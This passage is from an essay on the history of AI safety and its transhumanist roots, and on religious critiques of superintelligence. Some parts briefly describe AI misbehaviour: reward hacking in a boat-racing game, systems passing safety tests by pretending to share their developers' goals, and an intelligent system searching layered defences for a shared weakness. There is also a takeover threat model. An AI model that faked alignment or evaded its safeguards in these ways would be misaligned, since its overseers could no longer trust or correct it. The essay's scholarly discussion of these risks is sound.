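He argued against relinquishment on the grounds that faster computers reduce the intelligence needed to build an AI. A ban in the democracies would not stop that decline, so AI would come within reach of less law-abiding countries, then small groups, then a lone hacker, until finally someone might create it by accident. Faster computers would not make it any easier to work out how to make an AI friendly. He concluded that delay would increase the danger.

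This is true only if the delay also holds up safety research. Suppose powerful AI is 10 years away and the knowledge to make it safe is 15 years away. A ban that delays the AI by five years gives safety researchers enough time if they keep working, but achieves nothing if their research stops too. Yudkowsky feared that a campaign against AI would turn people against his own work. That fear was reasonable in 2001, but a government could ban AI development and still fund safety research.

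He also made two optimistic assumptions, both of which he later gave up. The first was that friendliness would take at most a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of the AI, even for a project in a hurry. The second was that the most advanced projects would have the researchers best able to handle the problem. His point about courts has lasted better, since inspectors can test how a system behaves but can't yet reliably tell what its goals are.

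### From "singularity" to "alignment"

Over the next decade the Singularity Institute's members changed how they described their work more than they changed their opinions. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) began *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* by saying that they did not know when an intelligence explosion would happen and were not interested in storytelling. They warned of machines that were indifferent rather than malicious. They gave only one sentence to the old hopes of ending disease, averting nuclear dangers and living richer lives. They still opposed Joy's approach, because these benefits and the advantages of being ahead would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce.

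On his website, Yudkowsky wrote that "Singularity" had acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations" and advised readers to "forget the word". He also declared everything he had written in 2002 or earlier completely obsolete, including the *Plan*, the *Principles* and the policy chapter. Critics should therefore not quote these as his present views, but they remain good evidence of what he believed when he founded the institute.

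The institute dropped "Singularity" from its name in 2013. The immediate reason was that Singularity University, which Kurzweil had helped to found, had bought the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit. According to MIRI (2013), the two organisations agreed on the change of name to avoid confusion. In Singularity University's announcement, the institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, said that the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000. He planned to spend the money from the sale on technical research and to hire mathematicians. MIRI's *Greetings From The Executive Director* adds that researchers had said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". The institute wanted to recruit people who did not think of themselves as members of a movement.

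The term "alignment" gradually replaced "Friendly AI". In 2014 Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, called for intelligence provably aligned with human values, and Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI published a research agenda on aligning superintelligence with human interests. The new term did not imply an end to death or scarcity. It also applied to ordinary software, so engineers with no interest in superintelligence could use it more easily.

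Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a much larger audience. He avoided the word "singularity", partly because of its utopian associations, but he still calculated how many minds the reachable universe might support. Goertzel (2015) reviewed the book and found that Yudkowsky had already put forward all its big ideas. He thought Bostrom's contribution was to present them carefully enough for academics and public figures to take them seriously. He also complained that both men often argued that a disaster was possible and then discussed it as if it were likely.

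Goertzel wanted to build general AI himself, so he had a reason to resist the warnings in Bostrom's book, and he admitted that his account was unfair to some of Bostrom's detailed work. His account also leaves out how much Bostrom and Yudkowsky learned from each other. Bostrom was citing Yudkowsky by 2002, but he had developed the concepts of the singleton and existential risk himself, and Yudkowsky's institute adopted the language of existential risk. Goertzel is more convincing about the change of mood. He remembered a young Yudkowsky who seemed more excited than frightened, and supporters who thought Yudkowsky might be the only person clever enough to solve the problem. By 2015 MIRI was trying to build a community of researchers instead.

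### Links to DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

The connection with DeepMind is the most direct. Shane Legg had worked for Goertzel's software company around 2000 and had argued with Yudkowsky online. He and Demis Hassabis both spoke at the Singularity Summit in 2010, the year they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. Yudkowsky introduced them to Peter Thiel, whose fund became one of the company's first investors. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, Legg ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered disease. Hassabis had instead come to AI through chess, computer games and neuroscience.

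OpenAI's founders were influenced more by Bostrom's book than by the old mailing lists. Elon Musk recommended it in August 2014. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he also recommended the book. Musk, Altman and several others founded OpenAI that December, and Thiel was among those who pledged money. In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got many of them interested in general AI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing Yudkowsky, who wanted the work stopped, but other accounts agree with the remark about DeepMind.

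Anthropic's links to transhumanist groups run mainly through effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded the company in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who became worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky, led its first funding round, which raised $124 million. He had earlier invested in DeepMind. The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, then a prominent effective altruist, led the next round in 2022 and was later convicted of fraud.

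The effective altruism movement came to support MIRI. The EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* reports that by July 2022 MIRI had received more than $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the movement. Open Philanthropy also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

People who feared superintelligence, or wanted it for transhumanist reasons, helped start DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the companies now trying to build it. They had less influence on how the companies developed afterward. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and Anthropic later raised most of its money from ordinary investors and large technology companies. The companies' technology came mainly from decades of university and industrial research on neural networks.

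### Sources outside transhumanism

Historians of AI safety disagree about where to begin. Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace the field to Bostrom and Yudkowsky in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. Critch and Russell start with fiction by Samuel Butler (1863) and Karel Čapek (1920), then cover Turing, Norbert Wiener and Good before anyone from the transhumanist mailing lists.

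The older sources did contain the main worry. Turing said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback), warned in 1960 that people had to be sure the purpose they put into a machine was the one they really wanted. He also wrote that year that an owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but the more intelligent the slave is, the more he will insist on doing things his own way (quoted in Harris 2022, *The History of AI Rights Research*).

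However, none of them founded a field. Good's proposed association did not form in time, and few people worked on controlling superintelligent machines for the next thirty years. Transhumanists were the first to build organisations around the problem, which others had already identified.

Russell approached it from within AI research. His textbook with Peter Norvig asked in 1995 what would happen if the field succeeded. In 2000 he and Andrew Ng published methods by which a machine could infer a person's goals from the person's behaviour. Later, in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues showed why a machine that is unsure what people want may let them switch it off. Suppose a robot is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. There are three things it can do:

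- If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it lets an owner who knows the answer decide, the owner will stop it whenever the action is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

The robot therefore does best by letting its owner control the switch. The argument fails if the robot is certain of its goal or if the owner often makes mistakes, and someone still has to build a robot that shares its owner's goals. The argument uses ordinary decision theory and takes nothing from transhumanism.

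The largest body of recent work grew out of machine learning. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei and five colleagues described practical research on accidents. Roytburg and Miller list its five problems:

- A system may damage things its goal does not mention.
- It may find a way to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.
- People may be unable to check everything it does.
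- It may do harm while trying things out.
- It may fail in conditions unlike those of its training.

Roytburg and Miller regard "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) as a technical version of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's concerns, and they connect its first problem with the paperclip-making superintelligence. Their view has some support, since Paul Christiano, one of the paper's six authors, had earlier written a mathematical paper with Yudkowsky. But Amodei and his colleagues used a cleaning robot as their example and said that discussing accidents did not usually require extreme scenarios. Engineers would have met these problems anyway. Later in 2016, a program that OpenAI had trained to play a boat-racing game drove the boat in circles, hitting targets for points instead of finishing the race.

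Research that grew out of transhumanist groups also had many links to mainstream AI research. Russell took Bostrom's book seriously, Andrew Critch had worked at MIRI, and Open Philanthropy supported Russell's research centre. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei, Legg and others trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly asking a person which of two short video clips looked better. Several of the people who developed this method had come to the subject through the debate about superintelligence, though the method didn't depend on any theory of the singularity. Transhumanists most influenced the question of how to control something much cleverer than people, and the early funding for research on it. They had much less influence on the methods that researchers now use.

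### Yudkowsky and Soares call for a halt

By 2025 Yudkowsky wanted governments to do what he had once told people to resist. He and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that September. In outline, they argue:

1. Companies do not design modern AI systems piece by piece. They grow them by automatically adjusting billions of numbers that nobody fully understands.
2. This training rewards good behaviour, but it may produce aims that lead to something very different once the system is powerful enough. Evolution, for example, gave people a taste for sugar because it supplied energy, and they invented sweeteners that supply none.
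3. A superintelligence could pursue almost any such aim better by taking the resources that people need to live.
4. People would lose a fight with it, and would have no second chance to correct their mistake.
5. So nobody should build a superintelligence with anything like present methods.

The second step is the hardest to judge. It shows that training can give a system the wrong aims, but not that those aims will nearly always be wrong enough to kill everyone. People eat sweeteners, but most still love their children, as evolution shaped them to. Developers can look for bad aims in weaker systems and correct them, although corrections that work on a weak system may fail on a strong one. Someone who gave the argument only a one-in-five chance of being right would still have a very good reason to want a halt.

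A proposed international treaty would put large collections of AI chips under inspection and stop research on more powerful methods. In 2001, Yudkowsky called this kind of agreement a capability that humanity did not possess. Training the strongest systems now takes huge data centres full of specialised chips, which are much easier to find than a lone programmer working at home.

His old argument about falling difficulty still applies, though. If a treaty capped the size of computers, but programmers halved the computing needed for a given result every year, after ten years the largest permitted computer could do the work of 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, of the original ones. The authors therefore want to restrict research as well as chips, which is close to Joy's proposal to limit knowledge.

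### The 2026 debate

In January 2026 Yudkowsky met More, Vita-More and Anders Sandberg online to discuss the future of AI. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports the discussion from the point of view of an avowed supporter of rapid AI development, and compares it to a revival of the Extropians list. Yudkowsky and Sandberg each thought he might have invented the paperclip maximiser example.

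More's position had hardly changed since his reply to Joy. He said everyone alive was dying of ageing, that AI could help, and that people should take into account the risk of not using it. Yudkowsky replied that nobody can see how today's systems work, and that a superintelligence built the same way would kill everyone. According to Mindplex, he proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke the rules. He would consider the policy a success if humanity survived, even if a conventional war resulted. Bostrom had suggested a similar policy for nanotechnology in 2002.

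Others preferred what safety engineers call the Swiss cheese model, in which several imperfect defences each catch some of what the others miss. If four defences each miss one dangerous act in five, and their failures are unrelated, all four miss only 0.2<sup>4</sup>, or one in 625. But a system that made a thousand attempts would have about an 80% chance of getting through at least once, and one that understood the defences could look for a weakness they shared. The model is a sensible way to deal with accidents and mistakes, but it works worst against an intelligent opponent, which is the case that worries Yudkowsky.

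Some participants suggested that people should enhance their own brains or merge with AI so that machines would not leave them behind. Max More had recommended this in 2000, and Yudkowsky was sceptical. Despite his doubts about merging, Yudkowsky is still a transhumanist. On his website, he recommends an essay arguing that if life is good and death is bad, this should be true at every age. He still wants much of what the Extropians wanted, but no longer thinks anyone knows how to get it safely from a superintelligence.

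Vita-More said that they were all good people who had known one another for decades, and that they were not aligned. Mindplex's reporter took this as a reason to accept some misalignment between people and machines, and even welcome it as a source of progress. But old friends can disagree for decades because none of them can impose an answer on the others, so the comparison is reassuring only while nobody is much stronger than the rest.

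## The objection that an aligned superintelligence is a substitute for God

The early transhumanists hoped for a machine that would know far more than any human, protect people from one another and end involuntary death. Many critics think this machine is God under another name. In his 2016 talk *The Idea That Eats Smart People*, Maciej Cegłowski said that the imagined machine has "all the attributes of God", and that even committed atheists can therefore talk themselves into the comforts of faith.

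"All" is an exaggeration. Classical theism, the account of God that many Jewish, Christian and Muslim philosophers have defended, includes some attributes that no machine could have:

| Attribute | God in classical theism | An aligned superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knows everything, including every thought | Knows vastly more than people do, but must gather evidence and compute |
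| Power | Can do anything that is logically possible | Can do what physics and its resources allow |
| Goodness | Cannot fail to be good | Is good only if its makers succeeded |
| Care for each person | Loves every person | Could attend to every person, but might feel nothing |
| Origin | Uncreated, and the source of everything else | Depends on its builders, its hardware and a supply of energy |
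| Worship | Deserves it | Deserves gratitude at most |

A superintelligence would still know far less than an omniscient God. Suppose small errors in a weather forecast double every two days. A machine that measured the atmosphere a million times more precisely than people do could forecast only about 40 days further ahead, because twenty doublings multiply an error by about a million. It would also have to wait more than four years for information from the nearest star beyond the sun.

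Individual care would be easier to provide. At Bostrom's figure of 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second for a human brain, a machine would need about 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations a second to give each of 8 billion people the full attention of a humanlike mind. That is less than a millionth of a billionth of the computing power he thought a civilisation could get from one star. Whether the machine would feel any love for them is a separate question. *One Half a Manifesto* (Lanier, 2000) compared attempts to prove that computers can have experiences with attempts to prove that God exists. Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, thought people decide such questions partly by faith.

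The most important difference between God and an aligned superintelligence is where their goodness comes from. In classical theism, God's goodness is inseparable from his knowledge and power, so the question of who made him good doesn't arise. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis denies that intelligence and goodness are connected in this way in machines. Yudkowsky once believed that greater intelligence brings greater goodness, and the comparison with God fits that belief better than the view that replaced it.

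A machine would not deserve worship for saving someone's life, or even for creating conscious people in a simulation. Parents create people too, and their children don't owe them worship.

### God's absolute and ordained power

In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, the historian Thomas Moynihan finds a more exact parallel in late medieval theology. Muslim and Christian scholars objected to the idea of a cosmos in which everything had to be as it is, because this seemed to limit God's freedom. Christian theologians came to distinguish two ways of speaking about God's power. His absolute power covers everything he could do without contradiction, and his ordained power covers what he can do consistently with the order he has chosen. For example, God could make fire cool things by his absolute power, but in the order he has chosen, fire burns. Moynihan thinks this resembles the distinction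 between unaligned and aligned superintelligence.

The parallel is useful up to a point. The theologians saw that people cannot infer what an agent will do from how powerful it is, and so need some other reason to expect it to treat them well.

But an aligned machine has absolute power too. It could kill everyone, and it is aligned because it won't. An unaligned machine may also follow an order of its own, such as making paperclips as efficiently as possible. The medieval distinction is therefore closer to the one between what a system can do and what it will do given its goals, which applies to both kinds of machine.

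The restraint also has a different source. God chooses his own order and cannot choose it by mistake, whereas engineers choose a machine's goals and may get them wrong. William of Ockham, the best-known theologian to stress God's absolute power, is usually read as holding that whatever God commanded would be right. If that were true of a superintelligence, there would be no alignment problem, because nothing it did could count as a failure.

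Moynihan adds that, according to some historians, fear of such a God drove René Descartes to look for something he could not doubt. Descartes imagined a powerful deceiver who made him wrong about almost everything. He then argued that God does not deceive, because God is perfect and deception is a defect. Safety researchers similarly worry that a clever enough system could pass their tests by pretending to share their goals. They can't use Descartes's answer, because great intelligence does not guarantee any other perfection.

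### People who welcomed the comparison

A few technologists have willingly called superintelligent AI a god. When asked in the documentary *Transcendent Man* (2009) whether God exists, Kurzweil answered, "Not yet." Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on self-driving cars at Google and Uber, founded a church called Way of the Future. The journalist Mark Harris reported in Wired in 2017 that its official purpose included the "worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". Levandowski closed the church at the end of 2020 and gave its funds, about $175,000, to a civil rights organisation. In 2023 he said he was reviving it.

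Levandowski told Wired that his god would not make lightning or hurricanes, but he asked what else people could call something a billion times smarter than the smartest human. He hoped it would treat people as beloved elders, and thought it more likely to do so if they welcomed it. This god is defined by intelligence alone, and people would honour it partly in the hope of good treatment. That is closer to appeasing a new ruler than to worship in most religions. Appeasement would also make little sense with an aligned machine, which would treat people well whether or not they praised it, or with a paperclip maximiser, whose behaviour would not depend on praise.

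### Tegmark's three gods

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark described a dozen possible futures with advanced AI, three of which are good tests for the objections to a godlike machine. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Aftermath Scenarios* describes the "protector god" as essentially all-knowing and all-powerful. This AI makes people happy by intervening only in ways that preserve their feeling of control, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists. The "benevolent dictator" runs society openly and enforces strict rules, and most people approve. In the "enslaved god" scenario, people confine a superintelligence and make it produce technology and wealth, which they may use well or badly.

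### The charge of idolatry

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note by two of its departments that Pope Francis approved, sets out the religious objection. Its argument is roughly this:

1. People long for a meaning and fulfilment that only communion with God can give.
2. As societies drift away from religion, some people look for these things in AI.
3. AI is a human product, trained on human material and kept going by human labour.
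4. To put a human product in God's place is idolatry.
5. People who do this are really worshipping humanity, and they become slaves to their own work.

The Vatican thinks AI may be more seductive than the idols of the Bible, which had mouths but could not speak. Chancey agrees in *AI Is Impressive. But It's Not Transcendent*, an article for the evangelical Gospel Coalition. He retells Isaiah's story of a carpenter who burns half a tree to bake his bread and prays to the other half. The carpenter's mistake was to worship something made, so an idol that could see, speak and reason would still be an idol. The objection would therefore still apply to a superintelligence that did everything its makers promised.

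The natural reply is that people can trust something without worshipping it, as patients trust surgeons with their lives. Chancey in effect accepts this, because he defines idolatry as seeking from something else what only God can provide. By that definition, asking a machine to cure cancer is no more idolatrous than asking a doctor to. He thinks that people who dream of uploading are confusedly seeking the resurrection, which may be true of some. But a thousand extra years are not eternal life, and a person might want them for the same ordinary reasons people want to recover from pneumonia. The charge of idolatry is fair against anyone who expects a machine to give life its meaning, but it is not an objection to making a powerful machine safe. The Vatican itself says that AI's potential threat to humanity's survival deserves serious attention, though it considers misuse by malicious people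 more pressing.

People who do not believe in God will reject the first premise, but they may still see some merit in the last. "Worshipping humanity" is an unkind but not absurd description of coherent extrapolated volition, since the machine would take its goal from humanity's own improved wishes. If those wishes were still cruel, people would have no higher authority to appeal to.

Pope Leo XIV returned to the subject in May 2026 in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical, which carries much more authority than a note by two departments. He was willing to include AI developers, and Christopher Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, spoke at the presentation, as the USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026) reports. Commbox's *Encyclical Letter Magnifica Humanitas of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV* quotes Leo's view that "humanity flourishes not despite limitations,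 but often through them". Leo is right to say "often", because illness can bring a family closer together, but few families would refuse a cure for dementia for that reason. Leo also denies that technical power by itself gives anyone the right to govern, which is a good objection to the Sysop whether or not God exists.

Nobody could knowingly worship a protector god that hid perfectly, but people might mistake its acts for providence and thank God for them. Its hiding would also raise a version of the problem of evil. About 55 million people die each year, and a machine that saved them all would reveal itself. It could secretly lead researchers to cures they would believe they had found themselves, but it would have to let many people die to preserve humanity's feeling of control over its own life. The benevolent dictator would more obviously tempt people to idolatry, although people can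 obey a ruler without worshipping it. The owners of an enslaved god would be unlikely to worship their own tool, but they best fit the Vatican's warning about humanity deifying itself.

### A god that excuses its makers

James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, is less worried about what people worship than about who benefits. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in the magazine Noema in December 2025, argues in outline:

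1. The loudest warnings about a godlike machine come from the people building it.
2. They describe its arrival as inevitable and the stakes as the survival of humanity.
3. Beside such stakes, questions about workers, surveillance, pollution and profit look trivial.
4. If the machine is coming anyway, the public can only hope that responsible people build it first, and the builders nominate themselves.
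5. So talk of a machine god gives its makers money and authority while it protects them from ordinary accountability.

Insurers call a flood or an earthquake an "act of God" when no one is to blame. O'Sullivan fears that companies will get the same excuse for their own decisions. The Vatican makes a similar point by quoting the philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, who thought it "unworthy to transfer responsibility from man to a machine".

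O'Sullivan is most convincing when he disputes that superintelligence is inevitable. When an executive says that nobody can stop it, he takes this to mean "you can't stop us". Companies choose to buy chips and hire researchers, and governments choose whether to let them. The neglected harms he cites are also real. For example, low-paid moderators suffer psychological trauma from viewing violent and abusive material so that AI systems can learn to filter it.

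But in one of his examples, fear of a catastrophe made AI developers more accountable. He complains that a 2023 American executive order put its strongest obligations on the developers of very large future models, who had to share technical information with the government and show that their models met safety limits. President Trump, who wanted fewer restrictions on AI, revoked the order in January 2025.

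O'Sullivan also writes that OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023 over doubts about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned. O'Sullivan concludes that the companies drop their talk of saving humanity when it conflicts with making money. That seems right, but it suggests that Altman got his job back because investors and staff supported him, rather than because anyone believed in a machine god.

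A warning that is useful to a company can still be true. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that superintelligence could kill everyone and conclude that the companies should stop developing it, which would be against the companies' interests. O'Sullivan himself proposes that developers prove their systems safe before releasing them and that international agreements limit the most dangerous research. Someone who believed in the danger would have more reason to want these rules. He also grants that the early safety thinkers clarified questions of control and long-term risk, and says that his argument does not depend on whether superintelligence arrives.

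His objection is strongest against the enslaved god. The people who controlled the machine would hold the power, and the scenario doesn't specify who chose them, though the public would at least know whom to blame. With a benevolent dictator, the builders would have given away everyone's power without asking, even if most people approved afterwards. With a protector god, the public would be unable to question either the machine or its makers, since many people would not know that there was anything to question.

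### People who no longer decide

Lanier's essay of 2000 is often a starting point for the complaint that a godlike machine would make people passive, but it is about people who diminish themselves to fit their machines, not about life under perfect care. In Turing's test, a computer succeeds if a judge can't tell it from a human. Turing took success to show that the computer had become intelligent, but Lanier pointed out that the human might have become less so. In his example, Americans borrowed money they didn't need because a crude program would then give them a better credit score, and so they made themselves stupid to make the software seem smart. He concluded that there is "no difference between machine autonomy and the abdication of human responsibility".

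This can be extended to a machine that really is wise. If it always knows better than Fred what will make his life go well, he has a good reason to take its advice about his job, then his marriage, and then what to have for lunch. Each decision to defer is sensible, but after enough of them he no longer decides anything himself, and he might not mind. The Vatican recalls the novelist Georges Bernanos's fear of people who learn from childhood to want only what machines can give. Such people would be satisfied, but this would not show that the machine was serving them well, because it would have helped to form their wishes.

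A defender of friendly AI can answer that Lanier's example is about bad software. People simplified themselves to suit the credit program because it could not understand them, whereas a superintelligence could. If people value making their own decisions, a machine that shared their values would leave many decisions to them, even bad ones. Yudkowsky wanted this, and wrote that a friendly AI should often hold back from intervening.

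The answer deals with a machine that interferes too much, but not with one that could interfere at any time. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave whose kind master never gives him an order is still not free, because the master could give one. By this standard, the machine's kindness would not be enough to make people free. They would also need some power over it, such as the ability to correct it or switch it off, and they could misuse that power. The designers of a guardian would therefore have to decide how much freedom and how much safety to give up.

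Moynihan has a related worry about fixing a machine's values to what people happen to believe now. He asks what a value would be worth if nobody could ever refine or reject it. Coherent extrapolated volition is at least meant to avoid fixing values in this way, since it could rewrite itself.

The protector god does badly here because it preserves people's feeling of control while hiding who is in charge. Most of their daily choices would still be real, but they could not object to an arrangement they did not know about. Under a benevolent dictator, they would have less freedom but know more about the arrangement, so they could at least argue with it. An enslaved god would give a few people enormous freedom to act and leave everyone else dependent on their goodwill.

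### Whether intelligence can be unlimited

Cegłowski himself objects that the idea of a machine with godlike abilities comes from religion, not engineering. He argues that nobody can define intelligence except by pointing to human beings, so nobody knows that it is a single quantity that could be maximised. A much cleverer mind might be crippled by despair or spend its time in contemplation. He also doubts that intelligence brings power over others. Stephen Hawking could not have talked his cat into a carrier, and in the 1930s Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to defeat the emus ruining farmers' crops.

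MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* answers a similar criticism by the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Bostrom never claimed that intelligence could be infinite or make a machine omnipotent. Human power has obvious limits, yet humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees, and a machine could have the same kind of advantage over humans. Cegłowski grants most of what this reply needs when he says, earlier in his talk, that there is no reason to think people are near the natural limit of intelligence, and that the cleverest possible mind might be twice or sixty thousand times as smart as a person. The emus also did worse in the end, when the Australian authorities paid bounties instead of sending soldiers and hunters claimed more than 57,000 bounties in six months of 1934.

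He was right in 2016 that progress in AI was coming from huge amounts of data and fairly simple neural networks. He inferred that such systems could improve themselves only by retraining on more data. That inference looks weak now that Claude does a substantial part of the research behind its successors.

His doubts weaken the transhumanists' hopes more than their fears, because a machine need only be better than people at achieving its goals to be dangerous, while a guardian of everyone would have to be almost perfect. If each of 8 billion people made 100 requests a day and the guardian wrongly allowed one request in a trillion, it would make a mistake about every 30 hours. If posthuman weapons were as powerful as Yudkowsky expected, one mistake might be catastrophic.

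Of Tegmark's three machines, the protector god is therefore the most vulnerable to Cegłowski's argument, because it has to manage the whole world without revealing itself. A benevolent dictator would need only much better information and more force than its opponents, which human governments have sometimes had. Limits on intelligence would help the owners of an enslaved god, because the captors in Vinge's comparison would have a far better chance of holding a prisoner who thought only twice as fast as they did.

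## Is belief in superintelligence a secular religion?

A secular religion is a belief system without professed gods that, according to its critics, functions as a religion or copies the structure of one. Belief in a coming superintelligence might be one even if the machine would be nothing like God. Critics have applied the label both to people who want to build a superintelligence and to people who want to stop it. Whether the label fits depends largely on what counts as a religion.

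### Two definitions

One can define religion by what its members believe. Raehme (2020), in *Is Transhumanism a Religion?*, concluded that transhumanism is not a religion. According to Horváth and Lovász (2026), in *Transhumanist Religious Experience*, he thought a religion must include a belief in supernatural beings or in "impersonal processes possessed of moral purpose". Most transhumanists believe in neither, so he called transhumanism an ideology.

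One can also define religion by what it does for people, such as giving them a purpose, a community, rituals and hope in the face of death. Juozelis (2021), in *Religious Dimensions in Transhumanist and Posthumanist Philosophies of Science*, sets aside belief in supernatural powers as the trivial definition before discussing others. Some transhumanists accept the comparison with religion on these terms. First Things' *Give Me That New Transhumanist Religion* quotes Giulio Prisco, who wants to spread the movement's ideas because they can give people meaning, peace and happiness, as the great religions have done. Messerly (2018), in *Is Transhumanism A Religion?*, grants that transhumanists and believers both want infinite life and bliss, but denies that this makes them alike, because transhumanists want to build a heaven with science and do not believe that one already exists.

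The two definitions sort people differently:

| Group | Religious by content? | Religious by function? |
|---|---|---|
| Mormon transhumanists | Yes, they believe in God and the resurrection | Yes |
| Followers of Kurzweil | Borderline, since he expects the whole universe to "wake up" | For some |
| The Singularitarians of 2000 | No | Largely, though they had little ritual |
| Engineers who test AI systems for faults | No | No, for most it is a job |

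The functional definition of religion is broad enough to include a political party or a football club, which can also give people friends, songs and something to live for. Since 2011, LessWrong members have held a winter ritual called Secular Solstice, with songs and speeches. But holding a ritual doesn't show whether the participants' beliefs about superintelligence are correct.

### Yudkowsky's rule against mysticism

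The early writers expected to be accused of starting a religion. In the *Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky required members to treat the singularity as a "natural, non-mystical, technologically triggered event". He classed pressing a button to make something happen as technology and chanting a spell to do it as magic. A Christian who expected the singularity to set off Armageddon could still join, but had to describe the two as separate events. Anyone whose real aim was Armageddon should call themselves an "Armageddonist" instead. He advised members with religious motives to mention them at most once and keep them out of the engineering. He feared that "a lot of loonies" would otherwise take over the word once the public heard about it.

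The rule excluded both magic and the idea that the singularity was humanity's inevitable destiny, which Yudkowsky objected to on moral grounds. He saw the singularity as a possible outcome that people had to cause. This view excludes the kind of impersonal process with a moral purpose that Raehme would count as religious. But Yudkowsky did not entirely avoid such ideas, since he still thought it likely that greater intelligence brings greater goodness, and a universe where that was true would have something like a moral direction.

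However, the same document functions much like a religious testimony. He wrote that when people imagine the most intelligent being they can, they will start to reshape themselves in its image. He said he could look any abused child or starving beggar in the eye because he was working to end all such suffering permanently. He wished that every unhappy person could know there was hope, though he added that it could "never be a promise". He felt no guilt about living comfortably while others suffered.

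He also tried to keep his readers from forming a church. He wrote that the principles were not articles of faith, that neither he nor the Singularity Institute had any authority over other Singularitarians, and that the last one alive should carry on alone. But he wanted members to regard anyone who broke the rule against mysticism as a poser, and churches also decide who is a true member. Members who followed the rule and kept the supernatural out of their beliefs could still get purpose and comfort from them, and there is no obvious reason why they shouldn't have.

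### What the scholars studied

In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble argued that technology and religion had "literally and historically" developed together. The Frailest Thing's *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code* (2015) quotes his insistence that he did not mean technology resembles a religion or has become a new one. His book includes a chapter on AI called "The Immortal Mind". To support such a claim, a historian has to find people whose religion shaped their work. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest whom Moynihan discusses, is a clear case. He thought technological civilisation was building a planetary brain, and that intelligence would eventually have to leave humanity behind. But someone can arrive at Good's argument about machines that design better machines without having heard of Teilhard.

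In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) and earlier essays, the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared popular books by Moravec and Kurzweil with Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writings such as 4 Ezra and Revelation, as Geraci and Robinson explain. He found that both groups of writers divide the world into good and bad, feel alienated from the present world, and hope to enter a better one in new bodies. For Moravec and Kurzweil, the bad part is largely the biological body. But Geraci chose two of the most enthusiastic writers on the subject, and he would have found much less to compare in a gloomier one such as Vinge.

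A similarity between texts also does not show that one caused the other. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci argued that there was a causal link, and that widespread Jewish and Christian ideas explain why so many Westerners expect to upload their minds. His best evidence is a contrast with Japan, where people also build advanced robots but often think about them differently. Japan differs from the West in many ways besides religion, so the contrast makes his explanation plausible but does not prove it.

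The intellectual historian Hava Tirosh-Samuelson calls transhumanism a "secular faith". Horváth and Lovász summarise her evidence, which includes Julian Huxley's search for a "religion without revelation" and the transhumanist hope of an end to death and to history as we know it. She also classes transhumanism as a new religious movement, the scholarly term for what most people call a cult. Horváth and Lovász object that she approves of Geraci's phrase "technoreligion for the masses", although such movements are supposed to be exclusive. The objection is weak, because early Christians were a small sect and wanted to convert everyone. Their better point, which they take from Raehme, is that she groups together people with very different aims, such as those who want better drugs for memory loss and those who are waiting for the end of history.

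The anthropologist Beth Singler did fieldwork among transhumanists and people preoccupied with superintelligence. In a 2019 article, she described hope at a transhumanist event and despair in an online discussion where people expected machines to dominate them. She thought both moods came from anxiety about the present. Two cases can't show how common either mood is, but they do show that the same expectation can comfort some people and distress others.

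Horváth and Lovász draw on the psychologist William James, who defined religion through people's private experiences of whatever they consider divine. He thought mystical experiences are hard to put into words, feel like knowledge, pass quickly and seem to come from outside the person. One of the article's examples is a Mormon transhumanist who felt gratitude and love for the hospital machines that kept her and her son alive during a difficult birth. Yudkowsky's sudden certainty on first reading about the singularity is perhaps a better example.

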